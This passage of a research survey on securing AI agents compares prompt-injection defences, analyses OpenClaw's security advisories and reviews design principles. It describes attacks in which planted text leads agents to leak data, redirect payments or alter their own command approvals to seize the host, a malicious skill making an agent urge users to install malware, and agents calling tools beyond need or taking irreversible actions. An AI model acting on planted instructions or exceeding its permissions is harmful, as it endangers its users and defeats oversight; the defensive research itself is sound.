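| CapScope, with separate permissions | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks asked for ordinary changes inside the project. With CapScope, the model was no more resistant and proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in all but three of those. In those three, the sub-agent had broader permissions than its work required, or planted text had influenced which permissions it received.

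CapScope more than doubled the average run time, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, while the median run took 208 seconds, less than the average. Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs failed because the initial permissions were too narrow, but those permissions would be harder to predict in larger projects. Bouras and colleagues also tested only one model. CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted program does, so an agent that runs the project's tests still needs a sandbox.

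Li and colleagues' ToolFence checks the details of each tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a particular bill. Text planted elsewhere might lead the agent to use the same payment tool and amount but change the recipient. ToolFence requires the recipient to come from the bill and allows only one payment, so it blocks a different recipient or a repeated payment. If the attacker wrote the bill, though, the recipient would come from the required source and the payment would go through.

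In Li and colleagues' ToolFence, a model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Open-ended tasks are hard to plan in advance, so if the agent later needs an action that the permissions don't cover, a separate model decides whether to add it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack and completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, 2 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. It took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, compared with about 13 times for CaMeL.

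Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to measure what each contributed. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the checks on the details of calls raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds permissions left the attack success rate about the same, but lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The fixed checks therefore provided most of the security, while the model helped the agent complete its tasks.

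### Where these systems still rely on a model

All five systems contain deterministic checks, which always return the same result for the same call under the same policy. But a check can enforce only the policy it is given, and language models still make decisions outside the check.

| System | What ordinary software does | What a language model does |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Runs the program, tracks labels and checks policies | Writes the program and processes untrusted data |
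| FIDES | Tracks labels, hides data and checks policies | Chooses each step and decides what to reveal |
| Progent | Matches calls to rules and detects wider permissions | Writes the rules and proposes changes |
| CapScope | Checks calls and keeps sub-agents within the task's limit | Proposes permissions for the task and each sub-agent |
| ToolFence | Checks the details, source, timing and number of calls | Turns the request into permissions and reviews additions |

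CaMeL and FIDES also need people to write policies and decide which data sources to trust. In their test, Costa and colleagues simplified that decision by marking a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. An organization can't do the same because it doesn't have a list of future attacks. If it wrongly marks a shared calendar as trusted, FIDES will treat everything in the calendar as trusted, including an attacker's instructions.

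Developers can avoid this work by treating all outside data as untrusted, but the agent will then refuse more legitimate requests. Progent, CapScope and ToolFence let a model write much of the policy. This saves labour, but if the model guesses wrong, the policy can block a necessary step or permit a harmful one.

### Attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain

AgentDojo's results depend on its tasks and attacks, and some of its tests are flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text replaces the information needed to pay it. No agent could complete that task, even if it resisted the attack.

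AgentDojo's fixed attacks can also become outdated. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks and compares them with the fixed ones. Fewer than 5% of the new attacks succeeded against CaMeL with any of five models, so CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the wording of AgentDojo's attacks.

Other kinds of attack are harder to stop. Li and colleagues tested the same defences on four benchmarks with Qwen3-max and measured how often attacks succeeded.

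| Benchmark | Kind of attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions hidden in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps of a task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

CaMeL's designers assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the MCPTox results don't contradict its guarantee. That assumption may not hold for an agent that connects to MCP servers written by strangers.

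Attacks in the AgentLAB benchmark spread instructions across several records that the agent reads during a long task, so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step. Li and colleagues found that these attacks could cause ToolFence's reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions. The attacks were optimized in advance and then kept unchanged, so an attacker who adapted them to ToolFence might succeed more often.

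## Can these weaknesses be patched one by one, or must the trust architecture change?

CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs start from a new trust architecture. Developers of most agents in use instead added features first and fixed security flaws as researchers reported them, so it matters how much such fixes can achieve.

A patch corrects one check in one component. If the mail assistant's sending tool accepted a recipient it should have refused, a patch would add the missing check to that tool. An architectural change alters which component decides whether to allow each request and what information it uses. For the mail assistant, this could mean sending every tool call through a single checkpoint that also receives a record of who asked for the call and where its details came from.

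The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Each advisory describes a flaw and usually its fix. The paper concludes that OpenClaw needs a coherent trust model more than it needs further patches.

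### How OpenClaw handles a message

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025 as a weekend project. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained 60,000 GitHub stars within four days of taking its present name in late January, and had more than 360,000 by late April. People run it on their own computers and give it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run shell commands, change files, control a browser and send messages.

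A request that needs a shell command passes through several components:

1. A channel adapter receives the message. OpenClaw has one for each of 15 messaging platforms, and each adapter checks whether the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people.
2. The gateway, which connects the other components and authenticates them, puts the message in a queue.
3. The agent runtime combines the message with earlier conversation, standing instructions and any installed skills, and sends all of it to the model.
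4. The model requests a command, and the gateway passes it to a process on the owner's computer.
5. That process applies the command policy, which compares the command with a list of permitted ones and looks for an approval. It then runs the command, either directly on the computer or inside a container.

### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by attack surface, the part of the system where an attacker would exploit the flaw, and mapped each surface to the stages of an attack. They took five stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods: gaining access, running code, obtaining credentials, gaining further privileges and causing harm. They added a sixth, context manipulation, in which an outsider changes what the model reads so that the model itself requests the harmful action. The command policy then receives what looks like an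 ordinary tool call.

The table compares the full set with an earlier snapshot from February.

| Attack surface | Advisories, February | Advisories, April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (file, browser and command tools) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
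| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, messages between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. An attacker who controls the gateway can reach every component it connects.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaws to three conditions: components assumed their inputs came from cooperative sources, each component made its own trust decisions, and OpenClaw enforced no policy on plugins at runtime.

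OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that the owner had written them. A malicious plugin or a misled agent that could change those settings could give the container access to the host computer it was supposed to protect. The isolation depended entirely on Docker's default settings until a fix added 691 lines of code and removed six.

### Why matching command text failed

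OpenClaw's command policy split the text of a command into parts and compared them with its list. The shell then interpreted the same text by its own, more complicated rules. Wherever the two interpretations differed, the shell could run something other than what the policy had approved.

In late February, OpenClaw's developers fixed three such differences within three days:

- The policy and the shell divided some commands into parts differently, so the policy missed a command nested inside another.
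- Some programs contain many smaller tools, including a shell. If the owner permanently approved such a program for one use, the approval also covered everything else it could run.
- Many tools accept shortened names for their options. The policy blocked a dangerous option only when its full name appeared.

The developers treated these as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all three to the assumption that a command's text reveals what the command will do. The policy relied on a list of known ways to run a program, but tools on a real computer can be combined in ways nobody has listed. For programs that contain other tools, the developers had to write a new module because there was no existing code to correct.

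Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the policy interpret a command as the shell would and refuse anything it can't interpret. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start an approved program directly, with a fixed list of arguments and no shell, so that the text would have only one interpretation. Neither remedy would reveal what the program itself does, so the build scripts that Zhang and colleagues described would remain a problem.

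OpenClaw has since tightened its approvals. In OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, an approval covers the exact command, the folder where it runs, its environment and the contents of the files it names. OpenClaw refuses to run the command if any of these has changed since the approval. It also refuses commands whose files it can't identify. Other rules still match tools by name, so denying the file-writing tool doesn't stop a shell command from writing files.

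### How moderate flaws combined into a severe one

The most serious case in the study combined flaws that advisories had separately rated moderate or high. A tool call could make OpenClaw connect to any gateway address, and OpenClaw sent its gateway credential when it connected. Anyone with that credential counted as an operator, and operators could use the ordinary route for running commands to edit the list of commands that needed no approval. Together, these flaws could give an attacker full control of the owner's computer if the agent was misled into making one tool call.

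Each component relied on an assumption that would be reasonable in a system with no attackers. The connection code was written as if only trusted components would give it an address, the tool code as if that address would be safe, and the gateway as if permission to run commands included permission to change the rules for running them. No component had access to the whole sequence, from the model's tool call to the command on the computer, so none could detect that an outsider's text might be behind it.

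Patches now block this attack. OpenClaw restricts the addresses and no longer lets the ordinary command route change approvals. The change to approvals alone would have blocked the last part of the attack, but the attacker would still have had an operator's credential. The argument for changing the architecture is that similar combinations of flaws may exist elsewhere, and rating each flaw's severity separately doesn't reveal them.

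The security company Snyk lists a similar flaw in its vulnerability database. A model misled by prompt injection could change protected operator settings through a different gateway function. In both cases, an agent's tool call could help loosen the rules meant to restrict the agent.

### Skills that carry the owner's authority

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an OpenClaw agent a new task. OpenClaw adds the instructions to the model's context at the start of a session and gives them the same trust as the owner's instructions. When Suwansathit and colleagues examined OpenClaw, it didn't use a signature or hash to check who had written a skill or whether anyone had altered it.

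One skill in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, was presented as a source of financial data but contained no financial functions. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user that a helper program was required, which was malware. A user who trusted the agent would install the program by hand, and the command policy would not apply because the agent didn't run the command.

Li, Shu and colleagues report that the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%, and that the total later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened.

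A better command policy wouldn't help here. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and marking third-party instructions so the model can tell them apart from the owner's. Signing would show that a skill hasn't changed since its author published it, but a malicious author can sign a skill too.

ClawHub now displays results from several scanners, according to OpenClaw, but a user may still be able to install a skill, with a warning, while its scan is pending or out of date. Native plugins, which add code rather than instructions to OpenClaw, run inside OpenClaw's process without a sandbox. Owners can restrict which plugins load and pin their versions, but they have to trust the ones they install.

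### What patches can fix

Many of the flaws were simple to fix. Messaging platforms give each account a permanent identifier, and most also display a name that the user can change. Several adapters accepted either one when they checked the owner's list of permitted senders. On Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass the check by adopting a permitted person's display name. On Telegram, someone who claimed a username that a permitted person had given up could gain access to the agent.

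The fix was to stop comparing names and accept only permanent identifiers. For Telegram, OpenClaw's developers also had to reverse an automated test that treated username matching as a feature. They wrote a tool to convert usernames in existing settings, since the fix would otherwise have locked out people the owners had allowed. Comparing names accounted for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, and one rule would have prevented all 13.

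Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the adapters should share a single identity check, which would be a small architectural change. A shared check is better mainly because developers can examine one check more carefully than many, and one repair fixes every platform. Sharing does not by itself reduce the expected number of vulnerable adapters. Suppose each of 15 adapters has its own check, with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, and the expected number of vulnerable adapters is 1.5. A shared check has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but an error would affect all 15 platforms, so the expected number is still 1.5.

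Other advisories also described mistakes that developers have known how to prevent for decades. In the February snapshot, ten concerned adapters that accepted requests without properly verifying that they came from the messaging platform. Another eight concerned file paths that led outside the folder meant to contain them.

The same is true beyond OpenClaw. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examines 295 GitHub advisories that refer to language-model software. Code injection was the most common type of weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The study found no kind of coding weakness specific to language models.

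In OpenClaw's case, only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concerned the context window, where flaws depend on how a model treats text. That small share doesn't show that ordinary security work can fix nearly everything, because it is a poor measure of how much prompt injection matters. The combined gateway attack, for example, could begin with planted text, but its flaws are counted under other headings.

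OpenClaw's rules for handling reports also affect the number of advisories. Its *Security trust model* lists findings that the project closes without action, including prompt injections that don't also bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. If the project followed the same rule in the spring, many successful prompt injections would never have become advisories. The same document attributes most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

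Flaws that involve the model may also be harder to patch. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how well 20 combinations of coding agents and models could repair known flaws. The 41 flaws in which a language model plays a part in the attack were consistently harder and more expensive to repair than 75 other flaws in related software. The test covered only automated repair, so the difference might be smaller for human developers.

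### A patch that changed the architecture

OpenClaw lets an agent in one session message an agent in another. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages as if the user had written them. An outsider who misled one agent could therefore use it to send instructions to another agent, which could not tell them from the user's own. The GitHub advisory for this flaw, *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026), rates it as high severity and calls it "confused-deputy style".

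Giving these messages a new role would have made them incompatible with the providers' interfaces, so OpenClaw's developers kept the role and attached a separate provenance record. The record identifies the source as an outside user, another session or the system. The code that builds an agent's memory now skips messages from other sessions, so they can't return later as part of the user's history. OpenClaw also adds a short note to these messages when it prepares the conversation for the model.

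This was a single patch in one release, but it gave every component information that none had before. The memory code can use the record to enforce a fixed rule, while the model receives only the note, which it may misinterpret like any other label.

The changeable names could be fixed with a local patch because the adapters already received each sender's permanent identifier and only had to use it. But the receiving session had no record of where a message came from, so no stricter check within that session could have separated another agent's words from the user's. This suggests that a local patch can work when a component already has the information it needs to decide correctly. Otherwise, another component has to supply that information, and the architecture has to change.

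OpenClaw has since extended the idea to memory. In OpenClaw's *Provenance*, each stored piece of text has a label giving its origin: the owner, an agent, an untrusted source or the system. OpenClaw keeps the label outside the text, so a planted sentence can't change it. Before the agent condenses its memories, ordinary software removes the untrusted ones.

OpenClaw applies a similar mark, which it calls "taint", during a task. After a tool returns content from the network, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes as untrusted for memory purposes until the user's next message. Content that arrives through other tools doesn't trigger the mark, so planted text in a local file could escape it. An agent with the right tools can also write directly to its memory files.

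### One policy boundary for every request

Suwansathit and colleagues propose using provenance to control actions as well as memory. Every piece of text that enters the model's context, including skills and tool results, would carry a tag, and a unified policy boundary would decide every request to run something on the owner's computer. This design adds provenance to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. The boundary would receive the exact command and its details, along with whether the request began with the owner, an agent or another session, and would apply the same rules no matter which components had handled the request.

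In the gateway case, such a boundary could have blocked an agent from choosing a new gateway address. It would have had to act at that point, because once an attacker had the credential, their requests would have looked like an operator's, and a provenance record based on that credential would have been wrong.

The boundary is still a proposal, and nobody has measured how many of the 470 flaws it would have prevented or how many legitimate requests it would refuse. FIDES, which uses provenance to decide which tool calls to allow, completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an unprotected agent. OpenClaw might see a similar drop, because its users give it open-ended work and often want it to act on what it reads.

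A unified boundary also concentrates risk. The gateway already sits between the other components, and it had more critical flaws than any other surface. A unified boundary would need much simpler code than the gateway to be safer. It wouldn't have stopped the malicious financial data skill, because the user installed that skill.

### What the advisory counts measure

The study covers one project in its first months of popularity, when Suwansathit and colleagues say it had no "mature disclosure process". Researchers filed 73 advisories by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 more by mid-April. The 150 arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first 73. Any project that grew as fast and attracted as many researchers might have received a large number of advisories.

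A few determined searchers can change the number of reported vulnerabilities. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, writes that his company's AI system found 15 vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks in February. Such systems have since become more productive. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the security company's project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, but warns that maintainers have to separate the real flaws from plausible false alarms.

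Advisory totals also depend on how they are counted. Li, Shu and colleagues cite public trackers that had recorded just over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, far fewer than the 470 in the study. OpenClaw's own public list had 647 by 27 August. If the 470 and 647 are comparable, new advisories fell from about six a day before mid-April to just over one a day afterwards. Patching may have removed many of the easier flaws, or researchers may have moved on.

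OpenClaw also compares its list of security advisories with that of Hermes Agent, a rival that has none in its own repository, although other organizations have published vulnerabilities in Hermes Agent. OpenClaw has an obvious interest in discounting the difference, but it's right that advisory counts don't measure safety.

The distribution of advisories across surfaces also depends on where researchers look. In February, the command policy was the largest category. By April, the gateway and the channels had overtaken it, accounting for 165 of the 280 advisories added between those months. The code probably changed less in that time than researchers' focus did.

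Suwansathit and colleagues base their structural argument less on the totals than on the fixes they examined closely. Those examples show convincingly that separate trust decisions can combine badly. However, the study sorts the advisories by location rather than cause, so it can't show what share of them an architectural change would have prevented. Some section-level figures also still come from the February snapshot.

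### How OpenClaw's trust design has changed

OpenClaw's developers have changed its architecture since April, but they haven't built the unified boundary. They have concentrated on separating the gateway, which holds credentials and settings, from the places where commands run.

OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes cloud workers, temporary machines that do a session's coding work. Each worker receives a credential that expires after ten minutes and permits only a fixed list of requests to the gateway. The worker holds no lasting credentials for the model provider, GitHub or a cloud service, so a misled agent can't steal them from the worker, though it can still misuse whatever its task requires. If the owner uses a local container instead, it has no network access by default, and OpenClaw checks twice which of the computer's folders the container may reach.

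All of this requires configuration. Sandboxing and approval prompts for shell commands are off by default, so a new installation runs commands directly on the gateway's computer without asking. OpenClaw describes this default as suitable for "a trusted single-operator assistant". Its "policy" feature checks whether an owner's settings meet a chosen standard, but OpenClaw says the feature doesn't enforce that standard on tool calls at runtime.

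The project also disagrees with Suwansathit and colleagues about where boundaries belong. It treats each gateway as one trust boundary, and everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read and message every other agent's sessions on the same gateway, and OpenClaw doesn't consider this a vulnerability in itself. It advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways, ideally on separate computers. Separate computers are easier to reason about than many internal checks, but this separation gives an owner little protection when their own agent reads a stranger's text.

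OpenClaw used to assume one user per gateway, but its current trust model also allows a team whose members trust each other, so more people may now share one trust boundary. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August, added shared cloud sessions. In a team, one misled agent could expose the work of several people who never used it.

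ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a later audit by Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. None was critical, and OpenClaw fixed all those that needed action.

The recurring causes resembled those from the spring. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps, components used different names for the same thing, and a check sometimes covered something other than the action that followed. Long-running agents added another problem, because OpenClaw has to enforce a withdrawn permission on tasks already under way. Months of patching had probably removed the worst flaws, but mistakes in how components worked together kept appearing.

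### Whether other frameworks have the same problem

Evidence from other frameworks supports the same conclusion, though nobody has published a comparable analysis of hundreds of advisories for a second agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research, reports that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes long known from older systems. It adds that agents interact with so many layers of a computer system that developers have to secure complex behaviour across all of them. These findings support patching familiar errors and also explain why such errors keep occurring.

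In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, Xu and Chen (2026) review research on agent security and find that attacks can spread from what the model reads to its actions, stored memory and other systems, while many defences protect only one component. They use OpenClaw as their case study, so their review is not fully independent confirmation. The 17 advisories in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* are better evidence on one point, because they show that other products have also allowed actions that did not match the approval given.

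Li, Shu and colleagues compared eight agent frameworks and found none that both ran mainly on the user's own computer and had security suitable for a large company. They argue that the features that made OpenClaw accessible, such as control through messaging apps, broad access to the computer and an open marketplace for skills, also caused its most serious vulnerabilities. If they are right, some of these weaknesses will remain, despite patches, as long as OpenClaw keeps those features.

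Hermes Agent avoids relying on internal checks. Its security policy states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." An owner can follow this policy by running the whole agent in a virtual machine, without waiting for a redesign. OpenClaw objects that a virtual machine protects the rest of the computer but doesn't separate the agent from credentials kept inside it. A misled mail assistant running there could still send mail with the user's token.

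Some companies therefore add both kinds of separation around an existing agent. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) promotes NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that always runs inside a sandbox. The agent can write to only two folders, and the sandbox blocks connections to unlisted addresses unless the operator approves them. OpenAI describes running such agents with trusted services outside the sandbox, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent. Neither approach requires OpenClaw's own checks to be flawless, but the sandbox and the outside services also need patches.

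## Which design principles have been proposed, and where do they conflict?

Someone still has to decide what a sandbox or an outside service should let through. Researchers, companies and government agencies have published principles for that decision, ranging from one-sentence rules to requirements for a whole authorization system.

### Seven requirements for authorization

Surapani and colleagues derived seven requirements from their review of 89 sources. Each responds to a way that existing systems fail:

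1. **Attributability:** every tool call leads back to a verified chain of principals, not just to a valid credential.
2. **Explicit delegation:** the system records which operations, objects, recipients and times the user permitted, in a form that a program can check.
3. **Monotonic attenuation:** no agent passes on more authority than it received.
4. **Aggregation bounds:** the task limits what an agent may learn by combining calls that are each permitted.
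5. **Temporal validity:** authority ends when the task ends or the user withdraws it, not only when a token expires.
6. **Runtime enforcement:** a control outside the model can refuse or change each call before it runs.
7. **Tamper-resistant audit:** the agent can't alter the record, and the record connects each action to a person.

In one example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, the permission allows up to $1,500, and a sub-agent finds a flight for $847. Runtime enforcement means checking the amount, the destination and the card before the payment. Temporal validity means that the permission to pay ends immediately if the user cancels the task halfway, even if the token would have worked for another hour.

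Surapani and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete or as short as possible. They think an organization that runs one agent with a fixed set of tools can start with attributability, runtime enforcement and audit, and add the rest as its system grows.

They also rated how well ten kinds of mechanism meet each requirement. Only two of the 70 ratings were "complete": sandboxing for runtime enforcement, and capabilities for attenuation. Even these two ratings apply only within the mechanism's own scope. For example, a sandbox can control every file a program touches without establishing whether the user wanted an email sent. No mechanism scored higher than "partial" for aggregation bounds.

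### When permitted calls add up to a forbidden result

Databases have long had an aggregation problem. Suppose a database reveals only total salaries. Someone asks for the total for a team of ten, then the total for everyone on the team except Ana. Each answer is permitted, but the difference between them is Ana's salary.

Agents make it harder to control what can be inferred about a user because they combine many kinds of information. A calendar entry marked "appointment", a location near a clinic and a pharmacy receipt could together reveal an illness that none would reveal alone. If the user only asked the assistant to find a free hour on Thursday, a limit on aggregation would keep it from drawing or passing on that conclusion. Checking each call separately can't prevent this, because each call is acceptable by itself.

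Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses the original task to limit how an agent combines information. Possible approaches include labels that follow data from tool to tool, a limit on the number of queries, and human approval before an agent uses a sensitive conclusion. Parisel's method of linking agents that can influence each other is related, but it examines permissions in advance and doesn't track what an agent has learned. Any such limit also makes assistants less useful, since people use them partly to combine information. A limit of five calendar searches might prevent the assistant from building a profile of a colleague, but also from finding a time when six people can meet.

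### Two rules about dangerous combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant text that leads such an agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises people who connect tools from different sources to avoid the combination entirely, because no vendor can protect them from every mixture of tools.

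The mail assistant has all three capabilities. Willison (2026) considers external communication by far the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, though planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. Because the mode reduces what ChatGPT can do, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk.

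It's hard to block every way an agent can leak data. Willison describes a web tool in Claude's chat product that was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. It also followed links on pages it had already opened, and the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the agent's choice of links could reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since blocked this. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the emails.

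Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, a mail assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without private data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

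Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm than Willison's. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' invitations and can delete calendar entries has all three of Meta's properties, because deleting an entry changes state. If it can't send anything, it doesn't have Willison's lethal trifecta.

The rule also lets an agent change its permissions during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. Meta adds that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and can't replace least privilege. Limiting an agent to email from trusted senders is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's email.

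### Risk lists and government advice

A broader list comes from OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its guides to software security risks. Reviewers included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name the ten risks:

- hijacked goals
- misused tools
- abused identities and privileges
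- compromised suppliers
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

OWASP's main design principle is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, by also limiting how much the agent may decide alone. For example, an assistant whose credentials let it send email might still be allowed only to draft it.

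Government agencies are stricter. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, in joint guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Their examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also want systems to check permissions at each call, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at startup and never rechecked.

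The UK's NCSC also advises that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC published more practical advice on 20 August, but the magazine reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost | Tested or argued for |
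|---|---|---|---|
| Seven requirements (Surapani and colleagues) | Authority widens, outlasts its purpose or loses its link to the user | New infrastructure and shared formats across services | Argued from the literature; researchers have tested some mechanisms, but none that fully limits aggregation |
| Avoid the lethal trifecta (Willison) | Planted text leads an agent to leak private data | The agent loses one of three useful capabilities | Argued from many reported attacks |
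| Rule of Two (Meta) | Prompt injection leads to leaks or harmful changes | Fewer features or more approvals | Argued from hypothetical examples |
| Least agency (OWASP) | An agent has more autonomy than its task needs | More work stays with people | Argued from incidents and expert judgement |
| Low-risk tasks only, with checks at each call (ASD's ACSC) | Broad or outdated permissions magnify a mistake or attack | Organizations give up many useful tasks | Argued from expert judgement and scenarios |

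The strongest experimental support comes from systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which enforce similar ideas. Their results don't directly apply to the broader rules, which leave developers to decide what counts as trusted, sensitive or low-risk.

### Points of agreement

Developers want much the same things as the security specialists. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, and one answered, "making autonomy bounded, observable and reversible". Of 175 responses, 35% included a request for agents that show what they are doing and why, 34% for limits such as permissions and security safeguards, and 19% for ways to undo or contain mistakes. At least one of these three requests appeared in 59% of responses, and 66% included a request for agents that do the work reliably.

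Narrow authority can be justified even when there is no attacker. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 720 requests in eight areas, including email and calendars. They compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request. Every model called more than necessary, with about 0.7 extra calls per request on average. Models rarely made extra calls when requests were precise, but they made more as the wording became vaguer. The test interpreted every request literally, so some users might have welcomed the calls it counted as extra.

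The researchers suggest that models behave as if missing a needed tool is worse than calling an unnecessary one. If missing it is r times as bad, a model does best on average by calling any tool whose chance of being needed exceeds 1/(1 + r). When r is 4, the threshold is 20%. This explains the pattern but doesn't establish how the models choose. Giving models an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced unnecessary calls without making them miss more of the tools they needed. But the researchers already knew the correct list, whereas a real system would have to work it out from the request.

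The proposals also widely agree on checks outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends deterministic controls such as sandboxes and least-privilege access. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make a model propose fewer bad calls, but want an independent control to make the final decision.

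An incident in August shows why it matters whether actions are reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. A mail assistant can make deletion reversible by moving messages to a trash folder. It can delay an outgoing email for a few minutes, but it can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read the email.

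In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what agents did. Logging only credentials isn't enough, because an attacker who misuses a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. Surapani and colleagues propose also recording the user's request, the chain of delegation, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule behind each decision. Such a log contains private data and is attractive to attackers, so it needs its own access limits.

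### Refusing a call without recognizing the attack

Surapani and colleagues trace how these ideas could work together in a calendar assistant:

1. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. The system permits reading that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, where one invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary information outside the company. The system labels the text as untrusted.
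3. The assistant tries to look up the salary. The check refuses because the personnel system is outside the task's permissions.
4. The assistant tries to send an email. The check refuses because the task doesn't include sending mail, and because untrusted text influenced the request.
5. The system records the decisions. The user can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the permissions.

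Neither refusal requires the system to recognize the invitation as malicious, but the result depends on where the check happens. The mail service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either allow all such messages or refuse them all. A check around the mail tool can enforce a list of recipients, but can't distinguish a planted request from the user's own. A check in the orchestrator can use the record of where the request came from, but calls that don't go through the orchestrator will bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places, whereas the unified policy boundary proposed for OpenClaw would put the decision in one place.

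### A permission table for the mail and calendar assistant

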